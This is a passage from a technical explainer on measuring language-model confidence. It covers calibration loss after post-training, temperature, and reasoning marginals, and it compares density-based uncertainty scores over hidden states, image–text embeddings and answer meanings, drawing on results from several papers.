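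In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the loss of calibration on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so each confidence is an exact likelihood. The post-trained models in this table received the questions in their normal chat format.

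| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated, and the average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Every Brier score also got worse, despite the gains in accuracy. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training itself. The chat template, which marks who wrote each message, added only 0.027. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B has an ECE of 0.42, which matches its error rate of 42%. The two would also match if the model gave a confidence of 1 to every answer it chose.

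A program can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true". This method, known as P(True), has the advantage of asking about correctness directly, and the result is again an exact likelihood. Its average ECE was 0.10 for the six base models and 0.29 for the post-trained ones in chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also changed who appeared to have given the answer. When an answer appeared as the model's own message, its P(True) was on average 0.158 higher than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, and the ECE was 0.098 higher. Placing the answer in the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. The difference also shows that P(True) is sensitive to framing, since whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gave it.

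### Temperature

Software that samples from a model often divides the token scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them to 0.84 and 0.16, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.60 and 0.40. A log-probability recorded after this step comes from the altered distribution.

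The log-loss argument applies at temperature 1, where the probabilities are those pretraining fitted. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature approaching zero, where every chosen token would have a probability of 1 and G-NLL would always be zero. G-NLL is informative only because it uses the probabilities from before temperature scaling. Two systems running the same model at different temperatures can therefore report different confidences for the same answer, unless both record the unscaled probabilities.

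### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the probabilities of the answer's tokens then depend on the steps already written. Imagine a question with only two possible reasoning paths. The model takes the first with probability 0.6 and then gives a certain answer with probability 0.99. It takes the second with probability 0.4 and then gives that answer with probability 0.02. The overall probability of the answer, called the marginal, is

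0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.602

A program that reads the answer's token probabilities on the first path gets 0.99. This is the exact probability of the answer given that path, but it doesn't account for the 40% chance of the other reasoning path.

Including the likelihood of the path doesn't solve the problem. In this example the first path and the answer have a joint probability of 0.594, close to the marginal, but only because there are two paths. A path of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a likelihood of about 7 × 10⁻¹². The exact marginal is a sum over every path the model could write, and no program can list them all.

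A program can estimate an answer's probability from sampled paths by averaging the answer's exact probability given each path, or by counting how often the answer appears. In the two-path example, with ten sampled paths, the standard errors are 0.150 for averaging and 0.155 for counting. Averaging is only slightly more precise because each path nearly determines its answer, so almost all the uncertainty is about which path the model takes.

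Even a perfect estimate of the marginal might be poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always correct, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. An answer with a marginal of 0.602 could therefore be nearly certain to be right, in which case 0.99 would be a better confidence, even though 0.99 ignores the other path. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, so a correction fitted to one dataset would worsen calibration on the other.

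The theory explains the failure in base models. Reasoning is useful because it reaches answers the network couldn't produce immediately, so the network can't predict the meaning of its answer before it starts reasoning.

### Language models built on flows and diffusion

Several of the language models designed around continuous vectors have exact likelihoods of some kind, but these are likelihoods of the vectors rather than of the answer.

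*Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes TarFlowLM. Its encoder turns each token into a random point drawn from that token's own Gaussian distribution, a normalizing flow models the sequence of points, and a decoder turns the points back into tokens. The flow uses Gaussian mixtures as layers. The mixture's cumulative distribution function turns a number drawn from the mixture into a value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function turns that value into a standard Gaussian one. Both steps are invertible, so the density of the points can be computed exactly.

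TarFlowLM trains on a lower bound on the text's likelihood, as a VAE does, because many sequences of points can produce the same text. Zhang and colleagues therefore report an upper bound on perplexity. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, their best version has a perplexity of at most 22.64, compared with exactly 17.54 for an ordinary autoregressive model. With a single Gaussian instead of the mixture, the bound was 148.21.

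Diffusion language models usually give bounds on likelihood too. In the same comparison, their upper bounds on perplexity ranged from 21.80 to 27.28. These bounds are useful for comparing models but aren't reliable for ranking individual answers.

In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026) apply a flow to a language model's reasoning. NF-CoT replaces the written reasoning steps of an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 internal vectors. The model draws each vector from a Gaussian whose means and standard deviations it computes from the question and the earlier vectors, so the sampled reasoning has an exact density. It then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. NF-CoT solved 68.8% of problems on the first attempt, averaged over five programming benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for the base model.

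NF-CoT has the same problem with the marginal as written reasoning, because the probability of an answer is an integral over all possible vectors. The density of one sampled sequence is also harder to interpret than the likelihood of a written path, because training uses two sets of coordinates connected by an invertible map, and the same reasoning generally has a different density in each. Tu and colleagues trained the system further with rewards for passing unit tests. This raised the average to 70.1% but moved the model away from the objective that the log-loss argument depends on.

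*Gumbel Straight Flow* (Kim, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow to imitate an autoregressive model and turn noise into a whole text in one or a few steps. This speeds up generation, but the flow no longer uses the chain rule, which gives the original model its exact likelihood. The original model could still score the finished text, but the result would be that model's probability for the text, not the flow's.

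The main results for these three systems are perplexities, pass rates and measures of sample quality, none of which measures calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues expect normalizing flows trained by maximum likelihood to have some weak form of calibration too, by the same argument as for base models, but they leave this for future work.

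## Fitting a density to the model's internal states

The scores in the previous section use the probabilities of output tokens. Other scores use hidden states, the vectors of activations that a model computes for each token at each layer. Suppose a hospital has collected a few thousand of a model's correct answers to drug questions, along with the hidden states the model computed while writing them. If the hidden states for a new answer fall in a region with few recorded states, the model has little record of success there, and the answer deserves less trust. A density fitted to the recorded states measures how sparse the region is.

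An internal state in a sparse region is only indirect evidence of an error, because models also make mistakes on familiar questions, and fitted densities are sometimes high for inputs unlike anything in the reference data.

Building a score of this kind takes six steps:

1. Choose one or more layers. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, but middle layers often carry more information about whether an answer is true.
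2. Decide what to do with the tokens. A 30-token answer has 30 hidden states per layer. A program can average them into one vector, keep only the last, or score each one and average the scores.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions if the vectors are too long for a reliable fit.
4. Choose the reference data, for example all of the model's answers to a set of questions, or only the correct ones.
5. Fit the density to the reference states.
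6. Compute the negative log-density of each new answer's states. A higher value means less trust.

### One Gaussian

The simplest choice in step 5 is a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a hidden state h with D entries, its log-density is

ln p(h) = −½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) − ½ ln det Σ − (D/2) ln 2π

Only the first term depends on h, so ranking hidden states by density gives the same order as ranking them by

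MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which papers on language models usually just call the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, a and b. Across good answers, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The distance is then (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36. It is 0.4 / 0.36, or about 1.1, for the state (1, 1) and 3.6 / 0.36, or 10, for (1, −1). Both states are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the density at (1, 1) is about 85 times as high because the two entries usually rise and fall together in good answers.

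A hidden state can also be far from the mean for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer, such as a rare word or an unusual format. In 2023 Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a general background corpus such as C4, a large collection of web text:

RMD(h) = MD(h) − MD₀(h)

Suppose one answer has a distance of 30 from the good answers and 28 from the background, and another has distances of 12 and 4. The plain distance makes the first answer look worse. Subtracting the background distance gives relative distances of 2 and 8, which makes the second look worse. The first answer is far from both the good answers and the background, while the second resembles ordinary text but not good answers. Half the relative distance is, up to a constant, the log of the likelihood ratio of the background density to the reference density.

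The covariance matrix is symmetric, so in D dimensions it has D(D + 1)/2 free entries. For D = 4,096, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about 8.4 million entries per layer, or 268 million for 32 layers. Storing them is easy, but estimating them takes a lot of data. A covariance matrix estimated from n vectors has a rank of at most n − 1, so with fewer than 4,097 vectors it has no inverse, and the distance is undefined without some adjustment.

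Projecting the states down to 100 dimensions cuts the free entries to 5,050, but may discard the directions that separate right answers from wrong ones. Keeping the tokens separate also helps, because a thousand answers of 30 tokens then give 30,000 vectors instead of 1,000, although tokens from the same answer are far from independent.

### Plain distances barely rank answers

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared 28 scores on four question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, MMLU, GSM8K and CoQA, which contains conversational questions about a passage. They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well each score ranks answers. To compute it, they reject answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the average quality of the rest. The PRR is the area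 under this curve gained over random rejection, divided by the area a perfect ordering would gain, so it is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ordering.

| Score | Mean PRR, Stable LM 2 12B | Mean PRR, Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the string | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.10 | 0.14 |
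| Hybrid of string probability and Mahalanobis distance | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Robust density estimation also uses a Mahalanobis distance, but in fewer dimensions and with a covariance estimate that is less sensitive to outliers. It did somewhat better but still far worse than the string probability, which needs no reference data. The hybrid combines the rankings from the distance and the string probability, and on average it did no better than the string probability alone.

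The averages are near zero, but the results varied by dataset. On TriviaQA, both Mahalanobis scores had a PRR of −0.14 for both models, so rejecting the most distant answers was worse than rejecting at random. On GSM8K, the plain distance reached 0.29 and 0.38, close to the string probability's 0.35 and 0.47. The hybrid reached 0.50 on GSM8K for Stable LM, the best result of any score. Distances may therefore provide some information about worked mathematics that the string probability does not, but they provided almost none about trivia.

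The setup was poorly suited to the distances. Vashurin and colleagues averaged the last layer's states over all the tokens of an answer and set aside 1,000 training examples for methods that need fitting. Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so 1,000 averaged vectors are too few to determine a full covariance matrix. The reference data also included the model's wrong answers, so an answer's closeness to that data is only a weak sign that it is correct.

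### Distances for each token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on LM-Polygraph, changed several of these choices in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. Their method starts with a set of prompts, the model's responses and a grade for each response.

On five datasets with clear right answers, they take the reference tokens from responses that match the reference answer exactly. On the other six, they take them from responses with an AlignScore (a model's rating of how well one text supports another) above 0.3. They then fit a mean and a covariance matrix to these tokens at every layer. For a new response, they average the tokens' Mahalanobis distances at each layer, which gives one number per layer. The relative version subtracts each token's distance to a background Gaussian before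 averaging.

With averaged hidden states, the PRR was usually close to zero or negative, as in LM-Polygraph, even when the states came from middle layers. Computing the distances for separate tokens gave better results on every dataset except SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries, and usually worked best at middle layers. Restricting the reference data to good responses raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.

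The best layer varies from task to task, so Vazhentsev and colleagues combine the layers with a regression. They split the graded responses in two, fit the Gaussians to the first part and compute the distances for the second. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, compresses the layer distances into ten features, f₁ to f₁₀. A linear regression then predicts the negative of each response's quality:

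uncertainty = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w₁₀f₁₀

After fitting the weights, they re-estimate the Gaussians on all the graded data. One version of the regression adds the string's probability as an eleventh feature.

The method therefore uses correctness labels twice, to choose the reference tokens and to fit the weights. Its output is a supervised prediction based on distances, no longer a density or a distance itself. The regression does not require a larger distance to mean more uncertainty. If large distances at some layer go with correct answers in the training data, a large distance there will lower the predicted uncertainty.

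The experiments covered eleven datasets: three for summarization, four for long-answer questions, two for reading comprehension, TriviaQA and MMLU. The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B on seven of them. SAPLMA is a supervised probe that trains a small neural network directly on the hidden states.

| Dataset | String probability | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA | Distance regression | Distance regression with string probability |
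| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

All the regressions here use relative distances. Over all eleven datasets, some with two measures of quality, the version with the string probability had an average rank of 2.9 among 14 methods, compared with 5.5 for SAPLMA and 7.8 for the string probability alone. The gains are large on MMLU, GSM8K and medical questions, but small or negative on short factual answers. Adding the distances to the string probability raised the PRR by 0.01 on TriviaQA and lowered it by about 0.03 on CoQA and 0.04 on SciQ. The method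 also did badly on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail when AlignScore measured quality, with a PRR of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for perplexity.

Because these methods depend on labels, they can do worse when the test data are unlike the training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and trained on 400 examples from each of the others. The regression with string probability fell from 0.35 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA and from 0.58 to 0.30 on MedQUAD, below the string probability alone in both cases. SAPLMA fell further on MedQUAD, from 0.49 to 0.13. A hybrid that combines the rankings of the regression and the string probability did better, scoring 0.28 and 0.36. These scores are almost the same as those of the string probability alone, so the distances added almost nothing on these two datasets. On MMLU the hybrid still clearly outperformed the string probability,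 0.77 to 0.41, even though none of its training data was multiple choice.

They also ran tests on single claims within longer texts by Mistral 7B. The distance regression had an AUROC of 0.65. Claim-conditioned probability, which measures how much of the alternative tokens' probability belongs to tokens that would leave the claim's meaning unchanged, had 0.72. A hybrid of the two reached 0.75, so here the distances did improve on claim-conditioned probability alone.

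The method adds 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that draw several samples add 315% to 700%. On most datasets, it worked nearly as well with 200 to 500 graded responses as with several thousand. But PRR and AUROC measure only ranking, so these results don't show whether the method's confidence is calibrated.

### Densities with more flexible shapes

A single Gaussian can describe only an ellipsoid, but the hidden states of good answers may form a more complicated shape. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry hidden state follows a standard Gaussian, and the second equals the square of the first plus standard Gaussian noise. The states form a curved band. A single Gaussian fitted to them has mean (0, 1), variances of 1 and 3, and no correlation. The state (2, 4) lies in the middle of the band but has a Mahalanobis distance of 4 + 9/3 = 7. The Gaussian wrongly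 treats (2, 0) as more typical, with a distance of only 4 + 1/3, or about 4.3, although it lies well outside the band.

One coupling layer of a normalizing flow fixes this. It leaves the first entry unchanged and subtracts its square from the second, which maps (2, 4) to (2, 0) and (2, 0) to (2, −4). Because the layer only shifts the second entry, the volume factor is 1, and the density of each state equals the standard Gaussian density at the point it maps to. The density of the state inside the band is now e⁸ (about 3,000) times that of the state outside it.

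For real hidden states, neural networks learn the shifts and scales, and successive layers alternate which half of the entries they leave unchanged. Scoring hidden states is a form of outlier detection, which *Normalizing Flows* (Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker, 2019) lists among the standard uses of density models.

Flow matching replaces the layers with a continuous flow, which it trains directly. Each training step draws a noise point z₀ and a reference state z₁, picks a random time t between 0 and 1, and computes the point (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁ on the line between them. A network takes this point and t as input and is trained to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀. Many lines cross near any given point, so the network learns the average velocity there. Training doesn't require computing determinants or solving differential equations.

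To score a state x, a program still has to integrate the divergence of the velocity v along the path from the noise point z₀, as with any continuous flow:

ln p(x) = ln p_base(z₀) − ∫ div v dt

The minus sign appears because the flow runs from noise to data, and a flow that spreads points out lowers the density. For example, the one-dimensional velocity v(z) = −0.693z halves each point's distance from zero in one unit of time. Its divergence is −0.693 everywhere, so over that time the flow adds 0.693 to the log-density. This doubles the density, because the points end up twice as close together.

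### A flow over image and text embeddings

CLIP, the best-known vision-language model, turns an image or a caption into a vector of length 1, called an embedding, and places matching images and captions close together. It can classify an image by finding the label whose embedding is closest. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) presents REPVLM, which uses flow matching to fit a density to these embeddings and takes the negative log-density as a measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty.

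Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, so the straight lines of ordinary flow matching would cut through its interior. REPVLM instead moves points along great circles, starting from a uniform distribution over the sphere. A single network handles both images and captions, with a switch indicating which it is processing. Ju and colleagues trained it separately on each of three public collections, using a million image–caption pairs each time. The gains leveled off after about 500,000 pairs.

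To save computation, the program approximates the log-density by using the random trace estimate described earlier and following each path in only five steps. One step was too few, and two gave unstable results. Computing the score adds 0.55 billion operations to the image model's 9.25 billion.

The main test rejects the 90% of images with the lowest density and measures how many of the rest the model classifies correctly. These are the results with the flow fitted to Conceptual Captions, one of the three collections:

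| Benchmark | REPVLM | Single Gaussian | Gaussian mixture | Similarity to the mean | Embedding length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Food101 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ObjectNet | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

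"Embedding length" is the length of the vector before the model rescales it to length 1. The flow does best on four of the six benchmarks, with its largest lead on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ordinary objects. On sketches and food photographs, the cosine similarity to the average embedding works better and needs no flow.

A more flexible density doesn't always give a better score. The Gaussian mixture did worse than the single Gaussian on every benchmark, and on sketches, accuracy on the remaining images fell as the program rejected more low-density ones. A mixture with full covariance matrices includes the single Gaussian as a special case, so the problem was probably in how the mixture was fitted or in restrictions on its covariances.

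Ju and colleagues describe the correlation between uncertainty and prediction error as near-perfect, but this doesn't show that the uncertainty is calibrated. Their figure is the rank correlation between the fraction of images rejected and the accuracy on the rest, so it equals 1 whenever accuracy rises at every step, however slightly. On sketches, several methods had a correlation of 1.000, although their accuracies after 90% rejection ranged from 0.61 to 0.67. On ImageNet, the model got 27% wrong even among the tenth of images with the highest density.

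Part of the reason is that REPVLM scores an image before the model has chosen a label. The density is the same whether the label turns out right or wrong, so it measures how familiar the image is. REPVLM's theoretical justification also assumes that common inputs have embeddings in dense regions. Ju and colleagues call this an empirical assumption because nobody has proved it for models like CLIP. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) extends the approach to the joint density of an image and a text, and to the density of each given the other. Its joint density gave higher accuracy after 90% rejection than REPVLM in all ten settings tested.

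### Exact densities inside language models

The counterpart for a language model would be to fit a flow to the hidden states behind its answers and test whether the flow's densities predict which answers are correct. Such tests are hard to find, and there may be none published. NF-CoT uses a flow that gives densities for internal reasoning vectors, but it mainly reports pass rates on programming problems.

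In the closest test, *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) fit a probabilistic circuit, another kind of model with exact likelihoods, to hidden states. The circuit builds a density over many variables from simple one-dimensional densities. Product nodes multiply the densities of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages, as in a mixture. One pass through the circuit computes the density at a hidden state, with no sampling or solver.

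The PCNET system uses a small neural network to compress the final layer's hidden state at the last token to 128 numbers. By default, it trains on 500 examples of factual and hallucinated text. One part of the training objective raises the density of factual states. The other penalizes the system when a factual state's log-density doesn't exceed a hallucinated state's by a set margin. The labels therefore shape both the density and the space it is defined on, which makes PCNET closer to a classifier than to a description of where good answers lie.

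Nielsen and colleagues tested PCNET on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. On TruthfulQA it was between 0.66 and 0.81. The negative log-likelihood of the tokens had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63 over the four datasets.

With only 100 training examples, PCNET already reached 0.99 on CoQA for the 1-billion-parameter model. A score that high from so little data could mean that the factual and hallucinated examples differ in something easier to detect than truth, such as style. The much lower scores on TruthfulQA, where the false answers are common misconceptions, would fit that explanation.

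PCNET's output is also not a true density. PCNET multiplies the log-density of each variable by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which raises the density to a power. If the density is a standard Gaussian and the factor is 0.5, the result integrates to 2.24 instead of 1. Nielsen and colleagues themselves call the circuit's output unnormalized. The program still computes this score exactly, and a constant error doesn't change the ranking. The paper's main detection results, AUROC and F1 (a measure of yes-or-no detection at one threshold), don't test whether the score could serve as a probability of being correct.

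## Fitting a density to the meanings of answers

A density over hidden states measures how closely a new answer's internal states resemble earlier ones. For the clinician asking about heparin, a density over meanings would be more useful, because it describes what the model might answer and how likely each meaning is. Semantic entropy gets similar information by sampling several answers to every question, so each answer takes several times as much computation. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict the distribution of meanings from the question alone, before the model answers. This appears to be the most direct attempt so far to fit an exact density to the meanings of a language model's answers.

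### From 32 sampled answers to a Gaussian mixture

Training uses 4,000 questions and takes five steps:

1. The language model answers each question 32 times at temperature 1, which gives 128,000 answers.
2. A separate model, EmbeddingGemma, turns each answer into an embedding of 128 numbers. Answers with similar meanings should lie close together.
3. Principal component analysis compresses each embedding to 16 numbers, or 32 for the tests of likelihood described below.
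4. The program records the language model's hidden state at the last token of the question, at one chosen layer.
5. A small network takes this hidden state and outputs the weights, means and standard deviations of a Gaussian mixture over the compressed embeddings.

Networks like the one in step 5 are called mixture density networks, and Bishop described them in 1994. For a question with hidden state h, the density at an answer embedding z is

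q(z given h) = w₁(h) N(z; μ₁(h), σ₁(h)) + … + w_K(h) N(z; μ_K(h), σ_K(h))

This is the Gaussian mixture from the first section, except that the weights, means and spreads depend on the question. Each component has its own standard deviation in every dimension but no correlations between dimensions, which keeps the output small. With ten components and 16 dimensions, the network outputs 10 weights, 160 means and 160 standard deviations. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of ln q over each question's 32 sampled embeddings, summed over all questions.

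The network has between 0.6 and 10 million parameters, while the language models have 3 to 8 billion, so it adds almost no computation beyond what the language model needs to read the question. The mixture's density can be computed exactly, but the mixture is only the network's estimate of how the language model's answers would be distributed, and that estimate can be poor.

### The entropy of the mixture

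One use of the mixture is to measure how widely the likely answers spread. The ordinary (Shannon) entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no general formula, so Phillips and colleagues use the order-2 Rényi entropy, which does:

H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz

The integral is larger when the density is concentrated, so H₂ is larger when the density is spread out. Squaring a mixture gives one term for each pair of components, and the integral of a product of two Gaussians is itself a value of a Gaussian. In one dimension,

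H₂ = −ln (sum over all i and j of wᵢ wⱼ N(μᵢ; μⱼ, √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)))

The mixture from the first section has weights 0.7 and 0.3, means 0 and 4, and standard deviations of 1. A component paired with itself gives N(0; 0, √2) = 0.282, and the two different components give N(0; 4, √2) = 0.0052. The sum is (0.49 + 0.09) × 0.282 + 2 × 0.21 × 0.0052 = 0.166, so H₂ is 1.80. A single component with standard deviation 1 would have an H₂ of 1.27.

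If both standard deviations shrink to 0.1, H₂ falls to −0.49, which is possible because a density can exceed 1. This is lower than the 1.27 of the single wide component, even though the narrow mixture could represent two conflicting answers and the wide component one answer in many wordings. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by first grouping answers with the same meaning. H₂ adds the variation within a meaning to the disagreement between meanings, and relies on the embedding model to keep the variation within a meaning small.

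### How well the entropy predicts errors

Phillips and colleagues tested seven models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from a version of MMLU without the answer options. Each model gave one answer per question at a temperature of 0.1, and Qwen3 8B, one of the seven models, graded the answers against the reference answers. The table gives the AUROC for predicting these grades, averaged over the models.

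| Score | TriviaQA | Open-ended MMLU | Extra answers sampled per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 |
| Supervised probe for correctness | 0.771 | 0.679 | None |
| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.628 | None |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | 0.699 | 0.647 | 32 |
| Entropy of the predicted mixture | 0.708 | 0.623 | None |

The mixture's entropy does about as well as the spread of the embeddings it was trained to imitate, and it needs no sampling after training. On TriviaQA it beats the spread for four of the seven models. Phillips and colleagues suggest one reason. If a model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the sampled spread is zero, but a network trained on thousands of other questions can still predict some uncertainty.

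However, a simpler probe that predicts semantic entropy as a single number from the same kind of hidden state beats the mixture on both datasets, so modeling the whole distribution doesn't improve the prediction of errors. The comparison with the sampled spread also depends on compressing the embeddings to 16 numbers. With all 128, the sampled spread reaches 0.757 on TriviaQA and the mixture only 0.703, because the extra detail improves the sampled spread but is too hard for the network to learn from 4,000 questions.

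The 0.708 may also be somewhat optimistic. Phillips and colleagues tried many network sizes and numbers of components, and the best AUROC they list for each model matches the main results. The average over all configurations was about 0.66. If they chose the best configurations using the test questions, the AUROC on new questions would probably be lower. Choosing them also requires correctness labels, though fitting the density doesn't.

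The network's size doesn't seem to limit how well it predicts errors. Going from one component to ten raised the average AUROC only from 0.648 to 0.666, and wider or deeper networks didn't help. Configurations tended to predict errors better when the network's entropy tracked the spread of the real samples more closely. The rank correlation between entropy and spread averaged 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. Phillips and colleagues conclude that one hidden state may not contain enough information about the coming answers. Giving the network the states from three layers raised the AUROC by 0.014 for Llama and 0.018 for Ministral, but lowered it by 0.032 for Qwen. They recommend checking the rank correlation on held-out questions before relying on the entropy.

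For three of the language models, Phillips and colleagues also tested each network on the dataset it had not trained on. AUROC averaged 0.04 to 0.05 lower than for networks trained on that dataset.

### Likely answers and true answers

Entropy gives one score per question. The density can also score a particular answer: embed the answer and compute ln q at that point. Phillips and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first test asked whether the likelihood could tell a model's own answer from an answer to some other question, and the second whether it could tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. These are the ranges of AUROC over the seven models:

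| Test | TriviaQA | Open-ended MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own answer or another question's answer | 0.895–0.989 | 0.923–0.985 |
| Correct or incorrect answer | 0.557–0.616 | 0.519–0.576 |

The density works very well for identifying answers that belong to the question, but it is nearly useless for telling whether an answer is true. On MMLU, four of the seven models score within two standard errors of 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

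The most likely explanation is that the density learned which answers the model would give. It was trained on the model's own answers, both right and wrong, and the training objective doesn't depend on which are true. On the heparin question, a perfect density would have a large peak around "protamine" and a smaller one around "vitamin K", because the model gives both answers. It would assign a very low value to "1969". Every incorrect answer in the second test is one the model gave at low temperature, so the density should assign it a high value.

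The first test is also fairly easy. A random answer from another question is often the wrong type, such as a year when the question asks for a person, so a density that had learned only the expected type of answer could do well. The likelihood may still help catch mismatches, and Phillips and colleagues suggest using it to detect corrupted caches and irrelevant retrieved documents.

A harder test used the four original options of each MMLU question, which are similar by design. The option with the highest density was correct 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For Llama 3.2 3B the figure was 34.6%. Phillips and colleagues describe this as approaching the 35.8% that the model gets right without options, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because guessing doesn't help without options. Someone who knew 35.8% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 52% with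 four options.

Phillips and colleagues instead attribute the weak result on correctness to the limits of predicting the density from the question alone, in a single pass, when other methods build it from fresh samples. The entropy results count somewhat against this. The spread of the predicted density predicts errors about as well as the spread of the real samples, so the approximation keeps at least some information about correctness. But a likelihood also depends on where the peaks are, and a network could get the spread roughly right while putting the peaks in slightly wrong places.

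The embeddings are another possible cause. If "1912" and "1915" have nearly the same embedding, no density over embeddings can favor one over the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) argues that uncertainty scores based on meaning should compare answers by whether they state the same fact. Replacing the usual comparison with this one in several published scores improved AUROC in every case.

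An experiment could separate these explanations, using test answers that Phillips and colleagues have already sampled. Placing a small Gaussian on the embedding of each of a question's 32 real samples would give a density without a predicting network. The same low-temperature answers could then be scored under that density and compared with the same grades. If the AUROC rises from about 0.6 to, say, 0.75, the single-pass approximation was the problem. If it stays near 0.6, the next step would be to replace the distances between embeddings with judgments of whether two answers state the same fact. A rise then would suggest that the embeddings were the problem. If the AUROC still doesn't move, the model's wrong answers are about as typical of its output as its right ones, and a better density wouldn't help.

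### A density built from fresh answers

Semantic density, the method that Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, resembles the second stage of this experiment. It compares the answer shown to the user with several reference answers that the model generates for the same question:

SD(y) = (p₁K(y, y₁) + … + p_M K(y, y_M)) / (p₁ + … + p_M)

Here y₁ to y_M are distinct reference answers, p₁ to p_M are their likelihoods under the language model, and K measures how similar two answers are in meaning.

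The formula adapts kernel density estimation, which places a small bump, the kernel, on each sample and adds up the bumps. Qiu and Miikkulainen imagine a space in which equivalent answers are at distance 0, unrelated answers at about 0.71 and contradictory answers at 1. With the kernel K = 1 − distance², these cases get values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The program never computes positions in this space. A smaller language model reads each pair of answers together with the question and estimates the probabilities that they are equivalent, unrelated or contradictory, and then

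K = 1 − P(contradictory) − ½ P(unrelated)

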